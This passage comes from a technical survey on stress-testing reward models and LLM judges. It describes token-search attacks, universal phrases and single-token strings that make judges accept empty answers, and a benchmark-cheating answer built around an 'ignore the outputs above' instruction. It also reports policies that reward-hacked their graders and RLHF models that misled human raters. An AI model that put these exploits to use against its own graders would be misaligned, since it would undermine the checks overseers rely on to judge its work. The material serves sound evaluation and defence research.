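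The team then adapted GCG to search for longer answers with the same 2-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring strings of two and three tokens were "LOVE" and "LIFE" with the asterisks that mark bold text, which scored 9.0 and 9.4. The asterisks add nothing to the answer, yet "LOVE" scored about twice as high with them as without them. When the team dropped the one-word limit and asked for the worst thing ever, a search starting from a row of x's produced a jumble that included "This famous response WINS!" and scored 7.5. The tables give no scores for good answers of similar length, so they don't show how much the reward model overrates these strings.

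### Continuous relaxation

Continuous relaxation first searches over mixtures of tokens, then forces each mixture back to a single real token. Each position holds nonnegative weights over the vocabulary that sum to 1, and the target receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. Because the weights can change smoothly, gradient ascent can adjust every position at once, whereas GCG swaps one token per step.

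The danger is that a mixture may score higher than any real token. In the toy example, half "sure" and half "wow" in position 1 gives the embedding (1, 1) and raises the score of "x x" by 2, although either token alone raises it by only 1. The attacker therefore subtracts a penalty and maximizes

r(mixed embeddings) − λ · Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the set of weights at position i, and H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v) is its entropy. Entropy is zero when one token has all the weight. The half-and-half mixture has an entropy of 0.69, so with λ = 2 it is worth 2 − 1.39 = 0.61, less than either token alone.

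It makes sense to begin with a small λ and raise it, because a large penalty at the start would fix the search on whichever tokens happened to lead. At the end, the attacker takes the token with the most weight in each position and scores the finished text. Only this final score counts, because rounding can lose much of the gain and the tokenizer may split the text into different tokens from the ones the search chose. The same method applies to process reward models, since their step scores also have gradients.

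### Searching without gradients

GCG and continuous relaxation both require the target's weights. The simplest alternative is random guessing, which *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) used as a baseline. This attack appends ten random tokens to a text and redraws all ten until a classifier gets the text wrong or the budget runs out. The paper also used BEAST, which keeps seven candidate suffixes. At each step, it samples seven possible next tokens for each suffix from a small language model, scores the 49 resulting suffixes, and keeps the best seven. Building a 25-token suffix takes about 1,200 scores. In a small test, these suffixes passed a filter designed to catch unnatural text.

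Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, went further in the direction of likely text. Their targets are judges that receive a question, a reference answer and a response, and reply "Yes" if the response is correct. The verdict depends on F, the judge's raw score for "No" minus its raw score for "Yes", so the judge accepts a response when F is below zero. For each of 50 sampled questions, the software does the following:

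1. It gives the judge's own language model the question and a cue to write the final step of a solution.
2. It keeps the 300 likeliest first tokens, then the 200 likeliest strings of two tokens, and so on down to five strings of seven tokens.
3. It puts each of these strings, up to 690 in all, into the judge's prompt as the entire response and keeps the ones that the judge accepts.

The software then ranks the strings by how many questions they worked on, breaking ties by average F. The verdict doesn't affect which strings the software generates, so the search can't find a rare exploit through gradual improvements, as GCG can. But every string it finds is one a language model might plausibly write.

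A string's perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a language model gives its tokens. Li and colleagues report perplexities of 1 to 100 for their strings and a million to a hundred million for strings found with gradients. Sampling from the model would produce a particular five-token string once in 100,000 attempts on average if its perplexity is 10, and once in 10³⁰ if its perplexity is a million. The paper also lists PAIR as a gradient-based method, but PAIR has a language model write readable prompts and uses no gradients.

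### One response or all of them

An attack can be tailored to one response or work on many. Howe and colleagues ran GCG on each text separately, which makes the attack very strong because the search can use any quirk of that text. On movie reviews, it fooled their smallest classifier almost every time and one with 12 billion parameters less than 20% of the time. The success rate rose smoothly with the computation used for the attack. For many texts, then, some suffix changes the classification, but the suffix may differ for each text.

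A universal string raises the score on most prompts without further search. An attacker finds one by searching for a string that raises the average score over a set of examples. Universal strings matter more for training than prompt-specific ones, because the policy can get a higher reward by using the same string across prompts.

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, built universal phrases one word at a time. At each step they tried every word in an English word list as the next word, added the resulting phrase to the end of each training text, and kept the word that gave the highest average score. The judge, a 3-billion-parameter model called FlanT5-xl, rated summaries and chat replies from 1 to 5.

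The search used only 40 summaries, two for each of 20 news passages. The test used the other 80 passages, with summaries from all 16 systems in the dataset, 14 of which were not used in the search. A four-word phrase raised the average rating from 3.73 to 4.74. It also improved a summary's average rank from 8.5 to 1.03 out of 16, so even the worst summary with the phrase added usually beat the best one without it. For chat replies, "informative supercomplete impeccable ovated" improved the average rank from 3.5 to 1.07 out of 6. Refining these two phrases with GCG made them less effective, with average ranks of 2.42 and 3.56.

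Phrases hardly worked when the same model compared two summaries instead of rating one. The four-word phrase for overall quality improved a summary's average rank only from 8.5 to 7.96, and its most effective shorter version, three words long, improved it to 6.97. Raina and colleagues suggested that this was because the judge compares each pair twice, once in each order, so the phrase has to push the verdict toward the first summary in one pass and toward the second in the other. They tested this by searching for new phrases with the attacked summary kept in one position, but these were only slightly more effective, so most of the resistance must have another cause.

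They also tried to detect the phrases by their perplexity. The best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from about 0.70 to 0.82. Half of the test texts contained a phrase, so flagging every text would have scored 0.67.

### Testing a universal string

Held-out prompts matter because a search tries so many strings that some will succeed by luck. Suppose that each of 128,000 tokens fools the judge on 10% of prompts, independently. If the attacker tests all of them on ten prompts, about 19 tokens will succeed on six or more, and the winner will look far more effective than it is. The attacker should fix the string before testing it on new prompts, preferably with responses from new writers too. The result should be compared with the target's error rate without the string and its error rate with random strings of the same length.

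In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested answers that stayed the same for every request on three benchmarks judged by GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares each answer with a reference model's, answers containing self-praise or instructions to the judge about what to output won less than 1% of the time.

An answer that imitated the benchmark's own template did much better. It contained an instruction to ignore the outputs above, followed by a fake request to output nothing and two empty answers. A judge that followed the instruction compared two identical answers and tended to pick the first, which the attackers had labeled so that choosing it counted as a win for their entry. This answer won 76.8% of comparisons after an adjustment for length. The team then added a prefix and improved it by changing tokens at random, keeping each change that helped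 on average over ten requests from a different, public dataset. After 384 steps, the win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 unseen requests was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. An optimized suffix without the fake template didn't work.

The exploit therefore works for any request, but it depends on the judge reading the answer inside a template. This gives no reason to expect that it would also work on a reward model that scores a plain prompt and response.

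### Short answers that judges accept

Some universal strings are much simpler. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them: a blank space, a period, a comma, a colon, and openers such as "Thought process:" and "Solution", which was also tried in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Each string was used as the entire response to every question in five sets of mathematics and general reasoning problems. The judges also received a reference answer, so they only had to detect that the response did not contain it.

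The table shows how often judges accepted these strings, both on average across strings and problem sets and for the worst combination. The last column gives each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark with human labels.

| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case | VerifyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
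| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |

Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate on the benchmark, but Qwen accepted the empty answers more than four times as often. The weaknesses also depend on the string and the dataset. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87% of the time but "Solution" only 0.1%. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of problems in the MATH dataset but never on a set of questions from many subjects. Testing a few strings on one dataset could easily miss flaws like these.

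Larger judges were not always safer. The Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low error rates and agreed well with GPT-4o, while the 32B and 72B models accepted more of the strings. Asking a judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72B model's average error rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7B model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Removing the question from the prompt helped more, cutting the 72B model's rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. With the question present, the judge may solve it and output "Yes" because the reference answer is correct, even though the response being graded is not. On a set of more open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs the question to grade such responses.

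*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks and eight defenses on ten judges and also found no model family that was robust throughout.

Li and colleagues used the ten hand-picked strings as the baseline for their search. They tested both on six general-purpose judges and four datasets. In 22 of the 24 pairings of judge and dataset, at least one string found by the search fooled the judge on more than 90% of the questions. At least one of the ten hand-picked strings fooled the judge on an average of 54% to 72% of questions in three of the datasets. On the fourth, GSM8K, the hand-picked strings did slightly better than the search, at 96.5% against 94.8%.

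The headline comparison favors the search because it counts a question as soon as any string works, and the search had far more strings. If 936 strings each fooled a judge on 1% of questions, independently of one another, at least one would work on 99.99% of the questions. Li and colleagues had 936 strings for Llama 3.3 70B on MATH, and together these covered 99.85% of the questions. The best single string covered 32.7% and the top ten covered 61.5%, less than the 68% for the ten hand-picked strings, so the search contributed more varied strings rather than stronger ones.

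The strings were also much less effective when they followed an ordinary wrong answer instead of replacing it. The success rate was 58% for the specialized math judge Omni-Judge, 27.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges, even though an attempt counted as a success if any one of several hundred strings worked.

The results of an automated search also need to be checked. Li and colleagues' search, run directly on Omni-Judge, returned 526 strings that the judge accepted. Of these, 491 contained a correct answer to one of the questions, so the judge was right to accept them. The other 35 each worked on only one question, so they were attacks fitted to a single question rather than universal ones.

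### How likely a policy is to write the string

Token searches measure a scorer's worst-case sensitivity, or how far its score can move if someone chooses the tokens with full knowledge of the scorer. They can show whether a scorer has a flaw, but training may never produce the strings they find.

The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty shows how much extra score a string needs to make up for being rare. Ten tokens with a perplexity of a million have a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, so with β = 0.5 they would need to score 69 points higher than an ordinary response. Ten tokens with a perplexity of 10 would need 11.5 points, and a one-word opener that the policy already writes once in a thousand responses would need only 3.5. Training can also reinforce only what it samples. A run with 512 responses per step would sample the one-word opener about once every two steps, but would essentially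 never sample the million-perplexity string.

This objection is strong against most strings found with gradients, but much weaker against short and likely ones. Zhao and colleagues came across theirs without searching, while training a policy with Qwen2.5 72B as the judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence surged. It had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution", which the judge kept rewarding. Policies trained by Li and colleagues likewise learned to submit blank answers without seeing the discovered strings, though a small policy trained against Omni-Judge never found the strings that work on that judge.

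## Testing learned rewards in simulated control and robotics

In simulated control and robotics, a reward model scores a trajectory, which is a sequence of observations and actions such as joint angles, game screens or video frames. A trajectory has to be physically possible, so an attacker usually has to train a policy to produce one instead of writing it down as they could with text. The inputs are mostly continuous numbers, so the reward model can score the result of a gradient step without the rounding to real tokens that spoils the same step in text.

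A simulator can often compute the true return, meaning the total reward under the task's real scoring rule, so checking quality takes almost no effort. Researchers can also generate preference labels from the true return instead of paying people to provide them, which rules out human error when the learned reward is wrong.

### Freezing the reward in Atari games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots while a person or a program compared clips of the agents' behavior, each one to two seconds long. The reward model scored each step, and a clip's score was the sum of its step scores. The team kept collecting comparisons of the agent's latest behavior during training. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the agents did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned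 to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. A beginner at Pong loses most points, so the early clips probably taught the reward model little about winning them.

In a test closer to a deliberate attack, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, froze the reward models from their most successful runs on nine games and trained new agents on them from scratch. In no game did the new agents do significantly better than the original ones. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and the learned reward rose while the game score fell sharply. The same reward models had helped train much better agents in the original runs, so a successful training run doesn't show that a reward model is free of exploits.

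Ibarz and colleagues attribute some of these exploits to the reward model giving rewards at the wrong time. A comparison of two clips shows which one earned more reward, but not at which step. Suppose picking up a key is worth 100 points, but the reward model gives 10 points for each of the ten steps before the pickup. The total for a clip of the whole approach is correct, but an agent that moves back and forth beside the key for 1,000 steps can earn up to 10,000 points without picking it up.

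When labeling continued during training, new labels penalized such behavior once it became common, and Ibarz and colleagues found no persistent exploits. But most of these labels came from the game score. Human labelers made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, and in Montezuma's Revenge they penalized deaths, which do not affect the game score, so the agent became passive. With human labels, a gap between learned reward and game score may therefore reflect the labelers' different goal rather than an error in the reward model.

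Choosing clips by how much several reward models disagreed about them did not help either team much. It hurt performance on some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than choosing clips at random.

### Accurate rewards that produce poor policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three simulated tasks: moving an arm's tip to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They generated error-free preferences from the true reward and gave the reward model all the information it needed. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

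| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's test accuracy | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success after training on the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success after training on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned reward's score for the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward's score for the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that the reward model was at fault, since it scored the worse policy higher on every task. For a simulated running robot, however, the optimizer failed to find behavior that the reward model rated highly. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 86% for the other policy, and the learned reward also scored it lower, at 191 compared with 816. A low true return therefore does not by itself show that an attacker has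 found an exploit.

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face. The reward should have depended on the spoon's distance from the mouth, but the reward model learned to use the signed difference in position. Both versions might give −30 when the spoon is 30 cm in front of the mouth and −10 when it is 10 cm in front, so they rank those positions identically. But when the spoon is 20 cm behind the mouth, the correct version gives −20 and the learned one gives +20, which is higher than its reward for feeding the person. The policy therefore moved the spoon behind the person's head.

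The test data could hardly have revealed this, because neither the training nor the test trajectories would have shown a policy skillfully pursuing the wrong goal. Tien and colleagues made the trajectories by mixing random actions into an expert policy, so the bad ones were clumsy attempts at the right task. The 52,326 training comparisons were all the pairs of just 324 trajectories, and the test pairs came from another 60 of the same kind.

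### Editing a state and reaching it

An attacker can also change the reward model's inputs directly, without training a policy. Tien and colleagues computed the gradient of the learned reward with respect to each input, which takes a single backward pass through the network. In the feeding task, the gradient for the signed difference kept the same sign throughout, but it should have reversed as the spoon passed the mouth.

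Gradients can understate a problem, though, because a variable with a small gradient can still dominate the score if the policy can change it enough. In the reaching task, the learned reward rose only slightly with the arm's speed, because speed and true reward happened to be weakly correlated in the training data. The policy exploited this by folding the arm and spinning it far faster than in the training data.

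Direct edits can also create impossible states. The reaching task's inputs include the cosine and sine of each joint angle, which are both about 0.71 at 45 degrees. A gradient step might increase the score by raising both to 0.9, but the squares of an angle's cosine and sine must sum to 1, and here they sum to 1.62, so no movement of the arm could produce that input. Similarly, changing individual pixels shows how sensitive a reward model is to its camera image, but a robot can change the image only by moving itself or the objects in view.

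If a trained policy reaches a state that the reward model overrates, the state is reachable and an optimizer can find it. If the policy finds no such state, the exploit may still exist, because the optimizer may have got stuck, as it did with the running robot. Editing states directly takes little compute and can show where to look. Training a policy can then test whether those states are reachable.

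### Adversarial imitation learning

In adversarial imitation learning, the reward model and the policy train against each other in alternation. The reward model is a classifier, called the discriminator, that learns to distinguish an expert's demonstrations from the policy's behavior. The policy earns reward for behavior that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016.

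This resembles an endless cycle of attack and repair, so the final discriminator might seem likely to be a robust reward model. The mathematics suggests otherwise. Let p_E be how often the expert visits a state and p_π how often the policy does. Given equal amounts of data from each, the best possible discriminator outputs

D = p_E / (p_E + p_π)

and one common choice of reward is

log D − log(1 − D) = log(p_E / p_π)

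Suppose a state makes up 30% of the expert's behavior and 10% of the policy's. Then D is 0.75 and the reward is 1.10. If the policy later spends 50% of its time in that state, D falls to 0.375 and the reward to −0.51, even though the state is as good as before.

Once the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero in every state they visit. A discriminator frozen at that point cannot train a new policy to prefer one of those states to another. In states that neither the original policy nor the expert visits, training has not determined the score, so errors like the one with the spoon can occur. The discriminator may also stop detecting old mistakes once they disappear from the policy's recent behavior. Ibarz and colleagues, by contrast, kept every labeled pair throughout training.

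The method also takes the expert's behavior as the standard. Ibarz and colleagues similarly labeled demonstrations automatically as better than clips from the initial policy. This helped in the three games that were hardest to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the demonstrations were poor.

Tien and colleagues trained a discriminator to distinguish the reward model's training data from the policy's behavior. As a safeguard, they used it to penalize the policy for moving away from that data. The policy exploited the combined reward and performed even worse than it had without the penalty.

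### Robot reward models that score video

Newer robot reward models are built on vision-language models, which process images and text together. They score a video of a robot against a written instruction, and their mistakes can be obvious to a person. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it, and that the same model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that successfully opened a drawer.

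In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three reward models with human ratings of real robot videos. The reward models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs as people did when the robot had to pick up and place an object, but only 52% to 62% when it had to use a tool, where guessing would give 50%. These figures count errors in both directions, so they don't measure overrating alone. In a separate test, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, and all three reward models raised its score as it did so. Tian and colleagues blame training data that consist mostly of successful attempts.

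The largest of these tests, in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), covers 27 evaluators and 1,117 videos of real robots. The videos include failures that look like success, such as wiping with an empty gripper or putting an object in the wrong place. Three evaluators scored at least half of these failures as high as the median completed attempt at the same task. Robometer, a reward model trained on more than a million robot trajectories, scored few of them that high.

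Liang and colleagues also tested whether scores fall when a robot loses progress, and no evaluator detected this reliably. A common test of robot reward models measures how closely the score follows elapsed time in successful videos. A control that ignored the video and reported only the elapsed time got a perfect 1.000, so a high result on that test is not evidence that a reward model recognizes failure.

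Robometer's good result on recorded failures did not make it safe to train on. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, froze it and fine-tuned a simulated robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot left the middle drawer insufficiently open and pulled the upper one further out instead. The initial policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and made this mistake 14.1% of the time. Training changed those rates as follows, in percentage points:

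| Reward used for training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A developer watching only the success rate would have seen an improvement. The reward model's accuracy also looked good, with a random success outscoring a random failure 85% of the time. But when the failure involved the wrong object, the success scored higher only 54% of the time, little better than chance. Wrong-object failures made up only 17% of the initial policy's failures. Most of the others made little progress and were easy to recognize, which kept the overall figure high.

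A stricter threshold helps if failures get lower scores than successes, but they don't always. On 40 hand-labeled trajectories, *VLAW* (2026) substantially reduced false successes by requiring a "yes" probability above 0.8. In one set of drawer attempts, however, Robometer's usual threshold of 0.6 accepted 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of successes.

Wrong-object failures can become more common even if they don't outscore successes. The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty implies that light optimization makes an outcome more frequent if its average score is above the average for the outcomes it can replace. Under Robometer, the initial policy's wrong-object failures averaged 0.61 and its successes 0.64, while all its attempts averaged 0.32. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-object failures.

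Luo and colleagues used this rule to make predictions for a second task, in which the robot had to stack a particular cube. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so it sometimes stacked the wrong cube instead of the correct one. In one of three arrangements, wrong stacks scored higher on average than correct ones, and the team predicted that training would fail only in this arrangement. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% there and eliminated them in the other two. The experiments cover only two tasks, and in both the initial policy already made the mistake fairly often, so they don't test whether training would discover a failure absent at the start.

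The drawer result also held on a real robot. In 120 trials each, policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on task completion. The 95% interval for the difference is wide, about 4 to 25 percentage points.

The simulator also allowed a repair that needed no new labels. After each attempt, the software put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images. The initial policy's wrong-drawer failures then scored 0.19 on average, below the 0.27 average for all its attempts, so the rule no longer predicted that they would become more common. Training on this reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82%, with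 no wrong stacks. Rendering the images again without moving the objects back did not help. The repair could fail on tasks where the robot has to move something the instruction doesn't mention, such as a box blocking the drawer.

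## Confirming that a highly scored output is bad

In the drawer experiments, a simulator recorded whether the robot had completed the task, but most text comes with no such record. A search returns outputs that score highly and may be bad. Beigi and colleagues filter their attacker's outputs because some of the high-scoring ones are good. The quality check that separates good outputs from bad ones also makes errors, which carry over into the reported success rate and any data used to retrain the reward model.

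The table lists seven kinds of check, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Check | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verification of an answer | Very little per output, once someone has the answers or tests | Covers only checkable tasks, and incomplete tests pass wrong programs |
| Gold reward model in a synthetic setting | One score per output | Stands for true quality only inside the experiment |
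| Edit known to make a correct answer wrong | One edit per output and a supply of correct answers | Reveals only the flaws that such edits trigger |
| Blinded human raters | Often a dollar or more per judgment | Miss subtle errors, especially when short of time |
| Judge | One or two model calls per output | Can share the target's weakness or dislike an odd style |
| Class of the policy that wrote the output | Nothing beyond training the policy | A policy trained to be bad sometimes writes good answers |
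| Disagreement among reward models | One more score per output | Says little when small, and misses errors that the models share |

Even exact verification depends on how unreadable answers are counted. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) edited correct mathematical solutions to make their final answers wrong, then compared each edited answer with the known one. If the software could not read the edited answer, they treated the edit as a failed attempt. Counting it as a wrong answer would have recorded formatting errors as exploits.

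A gold reward model ranks high as evidence because its scores supplied the target's training labels. Wherever the two disagree, the target has failed to learn its labels, even if people would agree with the target.

Even a "bad" policy produces some good answers, and a search for high scores is more likely to select them. The policy's class is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a highly scored answer is bad. Suppose that 10% of a "bad" policy's answers are good, and that the target reward model gives high scores to half of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 good ones and 45 bad ones score highly, so more than half of the apparent exploits are good answers. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that developers could collect human preferences on such answers before retraining on them.

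### False alarms when exploits are rare

Suppose a search returns 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are bad. A check catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, so it flags 45 bad outputs and 95 acceptable ones. Only 45 of the 140 flagged outputs are real exploits, even though the check is right 90% of the time, because acceptable outputs outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1.

A second check with the same error rates, applied to the 140 flagged outputs, helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. It helps much less if the two checks tend to make the same mistakes:

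| | Bad outputs flagged | Acceptable outputs flagged | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Both checks, independent errors | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Both checks, errors correlated at 0.39 | 42 | 43 | 50% |

The correlation of 0.39 is the average that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured between pairs of judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If the average correlation between errors is ρ, a panel of n judges is worth

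n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the nine judges this comes to 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.39, or 2.6.

Choosing judges from different model families helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product data with 21 judge configurations and found that their errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. But the panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. A person or a programmatic test is therefore a better second check than another judge.

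*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that a second judge can add little. The researchers attacked chatbots to make them comply with harmful requests, kept outputs that one judge had flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of these, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs.) On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges did only slightly better than guessing.

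Every harmless output in the sample had already been misjudged by one judge, so this doesn't show that judges are useless on ordinary text. But a second check has to handle such outputs. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on outputs that all the other judges got wrong.

If a developer needs only the number of bad outputs, a formula can correct for the false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt one that researchers have long used for medical screening:

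share that are bad = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of bad outputs that the check flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. The example gives (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.05, which corresponds to the 50 bad outputs but does not show which outputs are bad.

Someone has to estimate the two rates from labeled outputs. With 100 labeled outputs of each kind, the variance formula in the paper gives a 95% margin of about 7.5 percentage points around the estimate of 5%, so the result would be compatible with no exploits. Labeling 1,000 acceptable outputs instead of 100 would narrow the margin to 3.5 points. In this example, having people read the 140 flagged outputs would take less work.

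The labeled sample may contain a different mix of good and bad outputs than the candidates, but the check must have the same error rates on both. Suppose a developer measures a specificity of 90% on ordinary outputs, but the true specificity on attacked outputs is 80%. The check then flags 235 of the 1,000 candidates, and the formula gives an estimate of 17% bad when the true share is 5%.

### When the judge and the target share a weakness

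A judge that shares the target's weakness will miss successful attacks. This may be why Llama 405B confirmed so few of Adv-RM's attacks on a reward model also built on Llama. A judge that penalizes an unfamiliar style makes the opposite error and counts an answer as a successful attack when it is only odd. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment in which one stylistic change, an apologetic opening, shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

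The choice of judge can therefore determine how many real exploits are confirmed. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with the majority votes of human raters on 596 chatbot responses. Three judges found between 6% and 65% of the responses that people considered harmful. A classifier trained for the task found 97%, but a token-level attack with access to the classifier's weights reversed 21 of 30 correct and confident verdicts.

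A check is less reliable if it has already helped to choose the outputs. A search that keeps the candidates a judge rates lowest will collect some of that judge's mistakes, and using the same judge again will repeat them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared GCG with a version that used a judge's verdicts to guide the search. A different judge, JailJudge, then scored pairs of harmful and harmless outputs from one chatbot. The harmful output got the higher score in 64% of pairs for ordinary GCG and 48% for the guided version, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a single comparison, but it supports keeping at least one check out of the search.

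A developer can also test how style affects a judge's verdicts. If the target overrates text without punctuation, the developer can remove the punctuation from good answers and have the judge compare them with punctuated bad answers. If the judge ranks the bad answers higher, its verdicts on the attack outputs reflect their style.

Before this test, someone must decide whether missing punctuation is itself a serious defect. The human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* similarly had to label an output by whether the chatbot complied with the request, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful.

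### What human raters miss

Optimized outputs can fool people too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) gave early evidence of this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy on a reward model of human preferences. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, and did not know whether the output came from the model before or after training. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs, counting only problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

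| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters tried at least as hard with the trained model, using the full three minutes on questions in both cases and spending slightly longer on its programs. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, and its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote. When it was trained with the task-specific reward model, raters misjudged 58.5% of all its answers, more than they would have by guessing at random.

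Agreement among raters did not show that they were right. On the programming task, different people's ratings correlated at 0.63 with one another, but only at 0.49 with whether the program was correct. The ratings correlated more strongly, at 0.59, with results on the two simplest tests.

In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later questioned whether ordinary training had caused the effect. They report that the training code cut passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward only answers that sounded right. Wen and colleagues told the critics that these limits were part of the design and imitated realistic human evaluation, but their paper does not mention the limits.

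The critics repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using the full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had fallen slightly in the original experiment. When they restored the limits on information but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the other two experiments or the human study.

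The critique weakens the claim that standard training teaches models to mislead people, but the evidence about raters still stands. They approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers even before training. They had three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read.

Raters can do much better on a clearer task. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, outside labelers passed a quiz of ten labeled examples before using a five-point scale with a written definition for each level. The researchers reviewed 90 of the labelers' assignments and agreed with them on harmful versus harmless in 95% of cases. But judging whether a chatbot complied is easier than finding a subtle mistake, so a developer should measure raters' accuracy on the task at hand, for example by mixing in outputs with known errors and counting how many the raters miss.

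### What to count as a success

The loosest rule counts any reversal, however small. Even a target that is 90% accurate will almost certainly produce at least one reversal among 50 ordinary pairs.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. A check that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs has a 63% chance of flagging at least one when it is applied to 100 of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested a best-of-n attack that tried up to 10,000 times per request. On one chatbot it appeared to be the most successful attack, but it came last after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged outputs that were truly harmful. Results became more reliable when they collected several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first.

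A stricter rule requires a reversal larger than the noise. A developer can estimate the noise in the target's scores by scoring several paraphrases of the same response. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42, so only a gap above about 0.83 would be unusual at the 5% level. The check also needs a margin, which the developer can add by, for example, letting raters declare a tie.

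The strictest rule requires a large drop in quality. Bukharin and colleagues found that the synonym attack never succeeded under such a rule.

Shihab and Afrin show how the rate changes between these extremes. Every edit they counted turned a right answer into a wrong one, so they varied only how much the target's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, had to rise. They attacked solutions to 107 problems:

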